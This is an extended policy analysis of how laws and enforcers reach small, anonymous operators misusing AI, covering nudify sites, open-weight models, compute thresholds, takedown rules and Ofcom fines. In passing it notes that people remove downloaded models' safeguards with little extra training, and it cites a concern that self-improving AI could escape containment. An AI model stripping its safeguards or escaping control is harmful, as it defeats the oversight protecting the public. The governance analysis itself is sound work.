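Substitution can also make enforcement harder. A man who pays a nudify site leaves a payment record and depends on an operator whom a court might shut down. If he makes the same image on his own computer, the victim suffers as much, but there is less evidence and no operator to shut down. A measure that counts only additional images would miss this.

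Open-weight models also have benefits, because researchers can inspect them and security teams can run them on their own systems without sending sensitive data to another company. A full assessment would subtract the harms these uses prevent, though those are at least as hard to count as the harms the models cause.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most of the misuse described so far does not need the best models. People made fake sexual images with models from several years ago, and Puri cites experiments in which small downloadable models wrote political messages that were more persuasive than those by human writers. But rare, severe misuse, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid, may require abilities that only the strongest models have, so it matters how long open-weight models take to catch up.

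Estimates of this lag have generally shortened. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues give 6 to 12 months, citing sources published in 2024 and 2025. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year and said it had shortened over time. These estimates rely largely on tests of general ability, and an open-weight model could match a closed one on those tests and still be weaker at a particular dangerous task.

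The lag gives everyone else time to prepare. During 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. With a lag of less than a year, open-weight models of similar general ability would have appeared during 2026. The companies' monitoring and account bans do not apply to those models, so the protection from these safeguards was partly temporary.

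The strongest open-weight models need expensive computers and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the risk from them. The trade in altered models, by contrast, concentrates on small ones, and 41 percent are in the size range that suits home computers. But a skilled team can remove a large model's safeguards once and publish the result, and anyone who can afford to rent the hardware can then use it.

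The small actors in this case differ from the many hobbyists and scammers who account for most of the incidents counted. A well-funded group might carry out only one attack, but that attack could do more harm than a great deal of ordinary misuse. Suppose a catastrophe would do as much harm as a million ordinary frauds and has a one in ten chance of happening each year. Its expected harm would equal that of 100,000 frauds a year, but a database of incidents would probably have no record of it.

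*Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by mid-2025, but warns against treating that as evidence of safety. Arithmetic supports the warning, since a one in ten chance of catastrophe each year would still leave a 73 percent chance of three years without one. Three years without a catastrophe would be evidence against very high estimates of the risk, because a one in two chance each year would leave only a 12.5 percent chance of that happening. But it would not be enough to distinguish an annual risk of one in ten from one in a thousand with any confidence.

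One promising way for developers to reduce severe misuse before release is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A model that never learned a subject is harder to misuse than one trained to refuse questions about it. Casper and colleagues report that this filtering works better for whole technical fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, than for simple tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering can also fail if an attacker supplies the missing information while using the model. It would do little about fraud, because a model learns to write convincing scam emails from much the same text as ordinary emails.

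## Which laws reach small and anonymous operators

A law that orders developers to monitor misuse has no effect on downloaded copies of open-weight models. Other laws ban a type of tool regardless of who makes it, require platforms to remove images, or punish the people who publish them. Each kind of law still has to pass the three tests of reach: identification, authority and changed conduct.

### Duties that begin at a size threshold

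Three laws impose extra duties on developers whose models took a very large amount of computing to train, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications).

| Law | Who has the extra duties | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates | Duties since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
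| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds, after amendments | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU rules require these developers to test their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The two state laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Together they are starting to work as a national standard for catastrophic risk, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators.

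An enforcer can easily identify a company with revenue of $500 million, and such a company usually has assets that a court can seize. But the thresholds leave out small operators and the models they tend to use. Training the first public version of the image generator Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, according to its model card. Even at the chips' top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, that would be about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, or about one sixtieth of the EU threshold and one six-hundredth of California's.

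People who alter downloaded models generally fall outside the EU rules too. The Commission's guidelines normally give them the duties of a general-purpose model's developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, which is far more than is needed to remove a model's refusals.

Rules that apply only to large developers could still help indirectly if they made those developers prevent ordinary misuse of their products. SB 53 does little of this because it focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A scam that uses a cloned voice to cheat a pensioner falls far below that threshold. The EU's code of practice for large models concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation,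 so it does little about nudify apps either.

### Bans on nudification tools

The EU's ban on nudification tools, which took effect on 2 December 2026, applies to operators of any size. The AI Act covers anyone who offers an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based or registered.

The Act's fines are a weak threat to small firms. The maximum for a prohibited practice is the higher of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, but the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms. By the upper estimate of Mantzarlis and Lakatos, the average nudify website they studied earns about $424,000 a year. Seven percent of that is about $30,000, or 26 days of revenue. An operator who expects less than one fine a year could treat it as a business expense.

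The ban may matter more because it makes the product itself unlawful, so a host or payment company that receives a complaint no longer has to work out whether a particular image broke the law. Consent rules served the same purpose against the car warranty robocalls.

The ban also gives European authorities grounds to pursue some operators whom American courts struggle to reach. San Francisco City Attorney (2025) lists Defirex OÜ and CodeBionic Labs OÜ among the defendants in the city's suit against nudify sites. Estonian companies use the suffix OÜ. If the two companies are still registered in Estonia, an authority there could pursue them.

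Britain chose to use criminal law against nudification tools. In December 2025 the government announced new offences of creating or supplying them, and in January 2026 ministers said they would introduce the offences through the Crime and Policing Bill. A criminal offence can reach the person behind a company even if the company goes bankrupt. But prosecutors need that person to be in Britain or in a country that will extradite to Britain.

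Any ban has to define which tools it covers. A seller could evade a ban on tools designed to undress people by calling his product a face-swapping app. Banning every tool that can undress people would reach many ordinary photo editors, since most of the face-swapping apps that the Cornell and Georgetown researchers tested could make such images. A ban could instead cover only tools that lack reasonable safeguards, but a regulator would then have to judge the safeguards of hundreds of apps.

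Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both nudification apps and Grok but considers the law "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, federal judges have already blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could discourage parody and satire. Minnesota may have a better case, since fake nudes of private people have less claim to protection than political satire, but its case would be weaker if the law also restricts lawful pictures.

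The Minnesota suit also suggests that large developers will be the ones to challenge such bans in court, because they have products to defend and lawyers to do it. An anonymous site can ignore the law until someone finds its owner.

### Removal duties on platforms

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images without consent, and it also places a duty on platforms. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the ban applied from 19 May 2025, and platforms had another year to prepare for their duty.

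Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to let people report nonconsensual intimate images and must remove them and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek up to $53,088 per violation, so a platform that ignored 20 valid requests could owe more than $1 million.

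This approach resembles the fight against money laundering, where governments make banks check their customers. Nussbaum's forecast of offshore AI supports the view that small operators are beyond reach, but he expected governments to enlist large technology companies in the same way. He also warned that this might not work very well, since money laundering remains widespread despite these checks.

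In May 2026 the FTC reminded 15 major companies, including Meta, Apple, Discord and X, of their duties. About a week later it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, its first step against small operators under the removal rule. The FTC acknowledged in its template that the letters were not a formal determination that the companies had broken the law.

The FTC objected that the 12 companies gave victims no way to request removal of images on their platforms. The removal rule does not forbid making the images, so a nudify company could comply by adding a request form and answering requests within two days. The form would help few victims, because customers normally download the picture and share it elsewhere, and deleting the company's copy does not remove theirs. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, told Mantzarlis that it is "almost impossible to determine what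 website generated the images", so most victims would not know which company to ask.

The rule is better suited to the places where images spread. A victim who finds her picture on a social network knows where to send the request, and the network has assets and a reputation to protect. But she has to find the picture first, and others may have copied it before the network removes it. She may never learn of images that people share in private messages or keep on their own devices.

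### Prosecuting people who publish images

The Act's criminal provision applies to people, so it does not depend on the size of a business. For images of adults, prosecutors must show that the person depicted is identifiable and did not consent, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that publication was meant to cause harm or did cause it.

Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two people who allegedly posted thousands of fake images and videos. Their alleged victims included actresses, singers and people they knew, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. To pursue this case, prosecutors do not need to know which tool the defendants used or where its operator lives.

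The provision punishes publication, so it does not cover someone who makes an image and shows it to nobody. Nearly every state also has a law against sexual deepfakes, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, but the laws differ, and police have to find each offender separately. If a nudify site has 100,000 customers, prosecuting ten will do little to stop the rest unless the cases frighten them.

Prosecutors can also use the provision against an operator that publishes images itself. In June 2026 American authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake pornographic images and videos of women. This was the first seizure of web domains under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

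Italian police had told the Americans about the site. American investigators gathered evidence and shared it with France through the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, and French police opened their own inquiry. On 10 June they arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. Identifying and arresting the suspect and closing the site's addresses involved three governments. Investigating a scheme like the one Nussbaum imagined would require cooperation from more governments, some with little interest in helping. The CFAKE investigators were lucky that the trail led to France, which has laws against such images and a working relationship with American police.

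### What happened when enforcers pursued operators

Companies and regulators have also pursued small operators through civil suits and fines. The results vary widely, even for the same operator.

| Operator and enforcer | Identified | Under authority | Changed its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy Timeline; Meta | Yes | Sued in Hong Kong, where it is registered | Suit aimed at its advertising on Meta |
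| Briver; San Francisco | Yes | Yes, through a settlement | Agreed never to run such sites again |
| Itai Tech; San Francisco | Yes | Served, but expected to default | Unclear |
| Itai Tech; Ofcom | Yes | Paid £55,000 | Blocked British users |
| AVS Group; Ofcom | Partly | Fined £1.05 million, unpaid in early 2026 | Added age checks |
| 4chan; Ofcom | Yes | Disputes Ofcom's authority | Refused |

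Meta avoided the problem of foreign courts by suing Joy Timeline in Hong Kong, the company's home. But it asked the court to stop the company from advertising CrushAI apps on Meta's platforms, so the apps would remain available even if Meta won everything it asked for. Their owners could also advertise them elsewhere. An order against one company would not automatically bind another that took over the apps under a new name.

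San Francisco tried to close the sites themselves. Chiu said his office had "unmasked" people and companies hiding their identities, partly by contacting businesses that provided search or payment services to the sites, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. Some domain registrars and registries also helped take sites down. By June 2025, ten months after the city sued, ten sites were offline or blocked in California.

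By February 2026, only one more site had closed, for a total of 11. Chiu described these as among the sites his office "initially went after". If all 11 were in the original complaint, the city had closed 69 percent of the 16 sites in that complaint, but only half of the 22 nudifiers that the suit later covered. The slower pace suggests that the city reached the easier sites first.

Of the eight defendants the city had served by then, two had settled. The city expected default judgments, which courts issue against defendants who do not appear, against at least three. When the city sued, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Fortune (2024) that default could allow it to obtain orders affecting registrars, web hosts and payment processors, and so close sites whose owners never came to court. The operators could still look for new providers, as spammers did when they lost their web hosts.

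One of the three expected defaults was Itai Tech, which ran the nudify site Undress.cc. The company paid Ofcom a fine for having no age checks and failing to answer an information request. Hoddinott and Storey report in *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines* that it also blocked British users. Itai Tech may have found it cheaper to leave Britain and pay £55,000 than to defend a lawsuit in California that could close its business.

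Blocking British users did little for potential victims. It kept British children from seeing pornography on the site, as age checks are meant to do, but a nudify site's victims are the people in the photographs. A user in another country can still upload a picture of a woman in Manchester.

### How many of Ofcom's fines worked

Ofcom's fines give the best available figures on small services, although most of the fines concern age checks, illegal content or unanswered requests for information, and few concern AI. Griffiths (2026) reported in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two of the providers (18 percent) had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 percent of the amount fined.

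Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave MPs more detail two weeks later. According to a summary by the political blog Guido Fawkes, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), four sites had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged. If each site belongs to a different provider, only three of the 11 were known to have carried on as before. The summary does not account for the others, but AVS Group, a pornography company, is probably one of them. By December 2025 it had added age checks to all the sites under investigation, according to Ofcom's *Enforcing the Online Safety Act* (2025), and early in 2026 it still had not paid.

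AVS changed its conduct even though outsiders could not tell exactly who was behind it. According to Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, the BBC found that the company behind AVS's publishing platform shared an address in Belize with many other firms, and asked whether AVS knew about the investigation. The age checks suggest that someone did. Suzanne Cater, Ofcom's director of enforcement, said Ofcom measures success by outcomes, not by the money it recovers. That standard is convenient for Ofcom, which recovers little money, but the AVS case supports it.

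Collecting the fines is harder. By the end of June 2026, £6.1 million of the fines had been issued to nine companies that were based abroad or did not state where they were based, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). On 9 July Ofcom disclosed that it had not started civil recovery proceedings against anyone. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) explains that some providers incorporate in places where the public register requires little information. Ofcom must then find the people responsible before it can serve them with court papers, and a foreign court must recognise the British judgment.

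These figures do not show how small offshore operators behave in general. Griffiths wrote that Ofcom had concentrated on smaller services that posed specific risks, the vast majority of them overseas. The count also leaves out providers that complied before Ofcom fined them. Early in 2026 Ofcom said it had investigated 30 companies covering 96 sites, and that companies complied after it opened investigations.

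4chan, an American online forum, presents a different problem. It is easy to find and has lawyers, but it refused to pay £520,000 in fines, including £450,000 for having no age checks, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*. It also sued Ofcom, the UK regulator, in Washington. The court dismissed the case but remarked that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. 4chan's lawyer quotes the passage in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026). The remark was not a ruling, because Ofcom had not asked an American court to enforce a fine, but Dawes accepted that foreign courts could make some money unrecoverable.

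Few American platforms have been as defiant. By Byrne's count, Ofcom sent legal demands to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. He opposes Ofcom and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many cooperated. But his count does not show that the rest complied, because some may have ignored Ofcom without announcing it.

Ofcom can ask a court to have a service blocked in Britain only if the service is still breaking the Act's other rules, so an unpaid fine is not enough. A provider can therefore leave its fine unpaid and avoid Ofcom's strongest power by blocking British users itself. It could later remove the block and start again.

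Griffiths suggested changing the law so that Ofcom could seek orders against services that had left Britain but could easily return, or that had complied but not paid. Ofcom could also obtain "dynamic" orders, which would cover copies of a blocked site at new addresses without a return to court each time. Users could still get around a block with a VPN, software that makes them appear to be in another country.

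### Should duties follow size or risk?

Britain has already debated whether the strictest duties should apply to large services or dangerous ones. The Online Safety Act requires every service it covers, whatever its size, to deal with illegal content and to protect children who are likely to use it. Ofcom estimates that the Act covers more than 100,000 companies. Services in the top tier, Category 1, have additional duties, such as giving adults tools to avoid some harmful but legal content, offering users a way to verify their identity and applying their own rules consistently.

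The bill at first required a service to meet conditions on both its number of users and its features to enter this tier. In 2023 Baroness Morgan, a Conservative peer and former culture secretary, won an amendment that allowed ministers to set a threshold based on features alone. Her supporters wanted the strictest duties to cover small forums that encourage suicide or spread hatred.

Ofcom nevertheless recommended size thresholds for Category 1, the top tier, and the government adopted them, which kept small forums out however dangerous they were. A service enters Category 1 if it recommends content to users and has more than 34 million British users, about half the population. The threshold falls to 7 million if the service also lets users share other people's posts.

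The government relied on another part of the Act, under which ministers must consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads. Size is a reasonable guide to that and takes less work to check than risk. Spending one day assessing the risk of each regulated company would take about 450 years of staff time. Supporters of a risk test reply that a forum with a few thousand members can do serious harm to each of them, and that a rule based on reach gives those harms too little weight.

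A size test can also catch large services that do little harm. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the thresholds in court because it feared that Category 1 duties would endanger its volunteer editors. The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025 but left room for another if Ofcom put Wikipedia in Category 1.

The enforcement record weakens the case for moving small, hostile services into Category 1. A forum that refuses to add age checks is unlikely to build filtering tools even if a stricter law requires them. Extra duties would matter more for small services that are careless but respond to regulators, though some of those might block British users, including lawful ones.

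Ofcom has chosen which services to investigate based on risk, even though the extra duties depend on size. Its penalties have not closely followed size either. It fined 4chan and the file-sharing site Im.ge the same fixed £20,000 for failing to answer information requests. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, 4chan had hundreds of thousands of monthly British users and Im.ge had 855.

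## Should governance effort move? The argument premise by premise

Ofcom cannot investigate every service that the Online Safety Act covers, and legislators face a similar choice over AI misuse. If most of it comes from small actors, laws that put the heaviest duties on the largest developers may be aiming at the wrong companies. The full argument for moving effort away from large developers has three premises and a conclusion:

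1. Most AI misuse comes from small actors.
2. Duties on large developers do not affect those actors.
3. Governments have limited time, money and expertise.
4. Governments should therefore spend less effort on large developers and more elsewhere.

Each of the three premises is partly true. But the conclusion would not follow even if they were all entirely true, because the largest source of harm is not always where effort prevents the most harm.

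### Does most misuse come from small actors?

Some evidence supports this premise. By a rough estimate, unidentified scammers account for about 40 percent of the misuse entries in the AI Incident Database, and analysts who monitor child abuse forums say that offenders there prefer open-weight models. But Grok alone made an estimated 1.8 million to 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, which is evidence against the premise. Nobody has added up all kinds of misuse, so it is unproven, and it may be true for fraud but not for fake images.

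Even where small actors dominate misuse, there may be fewer of them than there seem to be. Three affiliate programmes accounted for about two thirds of the spam for pills, replicas and software that researchers traced in 2010. One enterprise placed about 5.19 billion car warranty calls in three months, and investigators connected more than 400 nudify apps and websites to one network. An official who accepts that small actors dominate could reasonably look for common owners and suppliers without concluding that developers matter less.

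### Do duties on large developers miss them?

Laws with size thresholds put no direct duties on small operators, but they may still change what those operators can do. An app that sends its users' requests to a large developer's servers is subject to that developer's limits. The Tokyo company whose app relied on Grok tightened its own settings after testers complained, but xAI could have refused the same requests from every such app at once.

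Downloaded models are harder to influence. Roughly three quarters of the altered text models on Hugging Face, counting copies, descend from models by four companies. A duty that applies before release could affect every later copy of a new model, but not models that people have already downloaded. The premise is therefore mostly true of models that are already public, and mostly false of hosted services and future releases.

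In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie says there are some severe harms that only developers can mitigate. His examples include models that help people hack a bank or make a biological weapon, and his remedies range from better safeguards to blocking some models altogether. Others can help too, since banks can fix their software and laboratories can refuse suspicious orders, but neither can stop a model from giving harmful advice.

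Developer duties also serve purposes unrelated to small actors. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. A company that misuses its own unreleased model is neither small nor anonymous, and it doesn't need an app store or phone carrier to do so.

### Is there one pool of effort?

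Governments have limited expertise in AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) start from the same premise in the Carnegie proposal, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that because regulators have so little time and technical skill, they should concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models.

Much of the effort is also hard to move. A specialist who tests models for biological risks probably wouldn't be much help in serving court papers on a nudify site. Some of the work against small operators costs governments little, because the phone industry runs the Industry Traceback Group and app stores employ their own reviewers. The two kinds of work compete mainly for legislators' time and public attention.

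The argument also assumes that most governance effort now goes to developers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a review of American state AI bills, found that most of them do not regulate how companies build AI systems. A count of bills is a poor measure of effort, because one contested law such as California's SB 53 may take more work than dozens of minor bills. Even so, the finding suggests there may be less effort to move away from developers than the argument implies.

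### A rule of thumb

Three numbers give a rough estimate of what a measure can achieve:

harm removed = share of harm passing through a point of control × fraction stopped there × (1 − displacement)

Suppose all three premises are true of everyday abuse, such as fake sexual images and small scams. Suppose also that small operators cause 70 percent of it and the other 30 percent passes through large developers' own products. If duties on those developers stop 60 percent of what passes through their products, and half of the stopped abuse resumes by another route, the duties remove 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9 percent of the abuse.

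A regulator could move that effort to the small operators, who are the larger source of harm. But many of them hide or live abroad. Suppose the effort stops only 10 percent of their abuse, and 70 percent of what it stops resumes under new names. The effort then removes 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 2.1 percent of the total harm, less than a quarter of what the developer duties achieved.

App stores may be a better place to put the effort. If half of the abuse comes through apps in the stores, the stores stop 40 percent of that, and 30 percent of the blocked abuse resumes elsewhere, total abuse falls by 14 percent (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7). So even if every premise holds, whether to move effort depends on where it would go.

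The figures look different for rare, severe misuse, such as an attempt to make a biological weapon. People attempting this may need the strongest models, which few companies offer, so they would have little use for an app store and few substitutes if a company turned them away.

| Harm | Where the duty falls | Share passing through | Fraction stopped | Displacement | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
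| Everyday abuse | Large developers | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Everyday abuse | Small operators | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.1% |
| Everyday abuse | App stores | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 14% |
| Rare, severe misuse | Large developers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 38% |
| Rare, severe misuse | App stores | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.4% |

All the inputs are invented, so the table cannot show which policy is best, but it does show which facts would change the answer. For everyday abuse, the app stores rank ahead of developers unless more than 55 percent of the abuse they block resumes elsewhere. Nobody has measured that share.

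The amount of displacement also depends on the period measured. The McColo shutdown prevented roughly a third of spam over four months but only about a ninth over a full year.

The choice between developers and stores also depends on how much of the total expected harm comes from severe misuse. If that fraction is *w*, developer duties remove 0.09(1 − *w*) + 0.384*w* of all harm and store duties remove 0.14(1 − *w*) + 0.014*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 12 percent, and developer duties remove more above that. For example, if the expected harm from catastrophic misuse equaled that of 100,000 ordinary frauds a year, developer duties would remove more harm unless everyday misuse did at least as much harm as about 740,000 frauds a year.

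The rule also leaves out cost. If the developer duties needed ten officials and the store duties needed twenty, the developer duties would remove more of the harm from everyday abuse per official, 0.9 percentage points against 0.7 for the store duties.

A government also can't simply add the results of two measures. An app in a store may run on a large developer's model, in which case the estimates for both measures would include the same prevented abuse. But when both measures are in force, people blocked by one have fewer alternatives, so the two together can achieve more than the separate estimates suggest.

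### Regulating the largest developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that legal duties should depend on the company, not on the model or its use. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They leave open what the duties should be. These could range from publishing information about risks to undergoing inspections as thorough as those at nuclear power plants.

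They prefer this test because the usual alternative, the amount of computing used in training, has become a weaker guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would also have to decide whether to count the computing used for failed training runs or for generating artificial training data. If a law instead applied only to models with dangerous abilities, developers could avoid it by not looking for those abilities.

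A company-wide law can also cover dangers that do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of an employee who sabotages safety systems, a foreign government that steals a valuable training method, and a developer that uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets.

A developer might try to evade the law by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. One reply is that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in corporate, labour and banking law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies.

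They find dangerous models from companies below the threshold harder to address. If such models became common, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". Strict rules on using or possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between governments. They still think the leading developers would need special rules, because the newest models would bring distinct dangers.

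Under the rule of thumb, the law's developer duties would remove about 10 percent of the harm instead of 38 if the share of severe misuse passing through large developers fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and displacement rose from 0.2 to 0.6. That is still about seven times what app stores would remove, so a better alternative would have to be something other than app stores, such as checks on orders for dangerous biological materials.

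Evidence that small actors cause most everyday abuse would not refute the argument, because the proposal is not meant to address that abuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that identity fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material are already illegal.

Others want stronger powers over the same companies. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* starts from Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from general release. No regulator could have required that decision. The article proposes that governments license the largest training runs and gain the power to halt a release. Governments would enforce this by controlling access to specialised chips and cloud computing, which a handful of companies supply.

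The power to halt a release would apply only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available, so it would not cover the private uses that concern Toh. Just Security also concedes that control over chips gives only temporary help.

The case for concentrating on the frontier can also rest on a danger other than misuse. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) raises the concern that AI systems will improve themselves until nobody can contain them. It proposes stopping frontier development, and argues that this would not require a ban on open-weight models because their makers lack the computing power for research on self-improving AI. The author works at a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument does not depend on who causes most misuse.

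### Regulating what people do with AI

Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have generally regulated how people use a technology, not how companies build it. No single law governs how companies build computers, but the law punishes people who use them to commit crimes. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies that would benefit from lighter duties on developers.

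For everyday misuse, this approach is attractive because it puts responsibility on the person who meant to do harm. It also applies whether the offender used a famous chatbot, a nudify app or a model run at home. Its weakness is that police still have to find and arrest the offender, who may be anonymous and abroad.

Rules on use can also burden people who mean no harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a business might have needed an assessment just to post a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

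This objection applies mainly to rules on ordinary uses. The Texas bill targeted discrimination, which can happen without anyone intending it, so its drafters had to cover a wide range of ordinary decisions. A law against deliberate abuse can be much narrower. For example, a ban on publishing fake nudes of someone without their consent places no requirements on an employer writing a job advertisement.

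Rules on use do little about severe misuse if the first offence is a catastrophe. Punishing one fraudster may deter others, and most fraud victims survive to report the crime. A person willing to release a pathogen may not care about prison, and prosecuting them would not undo the deaths.

### Duties on releasing open-weight models

Developers already try to control downloaded models through their terms of use, but with little success. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 106 had a policy listing prohibited uses, and 61.4 percent carried permissive licences. Such licences generally grant broad rights to use, change and share a model, so a separate list of prohibited uses may have no legal force.

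Chae and colleagues propose standard use policies, licences written for AI models, and a "safety card" that records where a model came from and how it behaved in tests. These measures could help honest businesses, including app makers who did not know what their product could produce. They would not stop a scammer, and the original developer would rarely find out about a violation.

*How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) proposes stronger duties that begin before release. Developers would pause new releases until they could show that removing a model's safeguards would cost about as much as training a similar model from scratch. The paper also proposes a public register, legal liability for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and some liability for sites that host models.

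The release test would be hard to pass, because researchers have repeatedly removed models' safeguards with little extra training. Harris also suggested treating a model as higher-risk if it met any one of several criteria, including training costs above $100,000, more than 10 billion parameters, or the ability to make highly realistic images, audio and video. The cost threshold is one ten-thousandth of the spending threshold in the Carnegie proposal. It would cover many universities and small companies, and the criterion for realistic media might cover hobbyists.

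Harris would reply that small developers can cause serious harm. In his account, a student at Berkeley installed an altered model on a laptop in 15 minutes and got answers to questions about making bombs. He did not want to end open development, and would have allowed releases that developers could show were safe. But his own example of GPT-4chan, a hate-speech model, shows how little a host can do after a model is released. People had downloaded it more than 1,500 times before Hugging Face removed it, and it remained available elsewhere.

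A duty in one country may also send users to another country's models. Most of the more capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Suppose half of one kind of abuse relies on American open-weight models, and a release duty would stop 60 percent of that half if no one switched models. If 90 percent of the blocked users switched to Chinese models, the duty would prevent 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 3 percent of the abuse.

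Hedlin argues that the United States should instead make it a national priority to develop safer open-weight models. This could help if people chose these models over less safe ones. Since users can remove a model's refusals, its safety would have to come from something more durable, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

Chinese policy could change the estimate of displacement. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in July 2026 but also called for security and control, and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance these aims. If it restricted releases, American users would have fewer Chinese models to switch to, so an American duty would achieve more.

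Export controls have limits too. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain. American courts might also treat a licensing requirement for model weights as a restriction on speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include constitutional protections for speech.

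Companies on each side of the debate have money at stake. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, organised an industry letter against limiting those models. Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic, which had released no open-weight models, did not sign. Limits would protect companies that sell access to their own models from cheaper competition. That is a reason to be cautious about those companies' support for limits, but it does not show that the dangers are imaginary.

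### When small models defeat compute thresholds

A threshold based on training compute gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months. If that continued, after about 28 months a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations using 10²⁵, and so stay outside the EU's extra duties. Given the estimate's margin of error, this could take anywhere from 18 to 43 months.

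These thresholds still suit the largest training runs, and Kembery does not call for abandoning them. He argues that governments also need to protect the algorithms and data that make small models capable, and to watch for training spread across many smaller computers.

The model size needed for a given task is falling too. Puri found that the size needed to reach a particular score on a set of standard tests fell about tenfold in a year. Developers may have trained models to do well on such tests, so the practical gain is probably smaller. But he also estimated that ten older data-centre chips, which an attacker could buy second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would be enough for all the disinformation, fraud and blackmail campaigns he simulated.

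Lowering the thresholds, the obvious response, would affect honest work first. Puri estimated that five ordinary tasks, including transcribing customer service calls and predicting protein structures, each need more computing than any of the simulated campaigns. An attacker could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content with the computing used for one typical biomedical experiment.

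Defenders of compute rules reply that the rules still limit the size of an attack. Puri accepts this for threats such as drone swarms and mass surveillance, where more computing means more harm. The argument is less convincing for influence campaigns, because the Brexit campaign he used as a model involved only about 50,000 to 100,000 posts.

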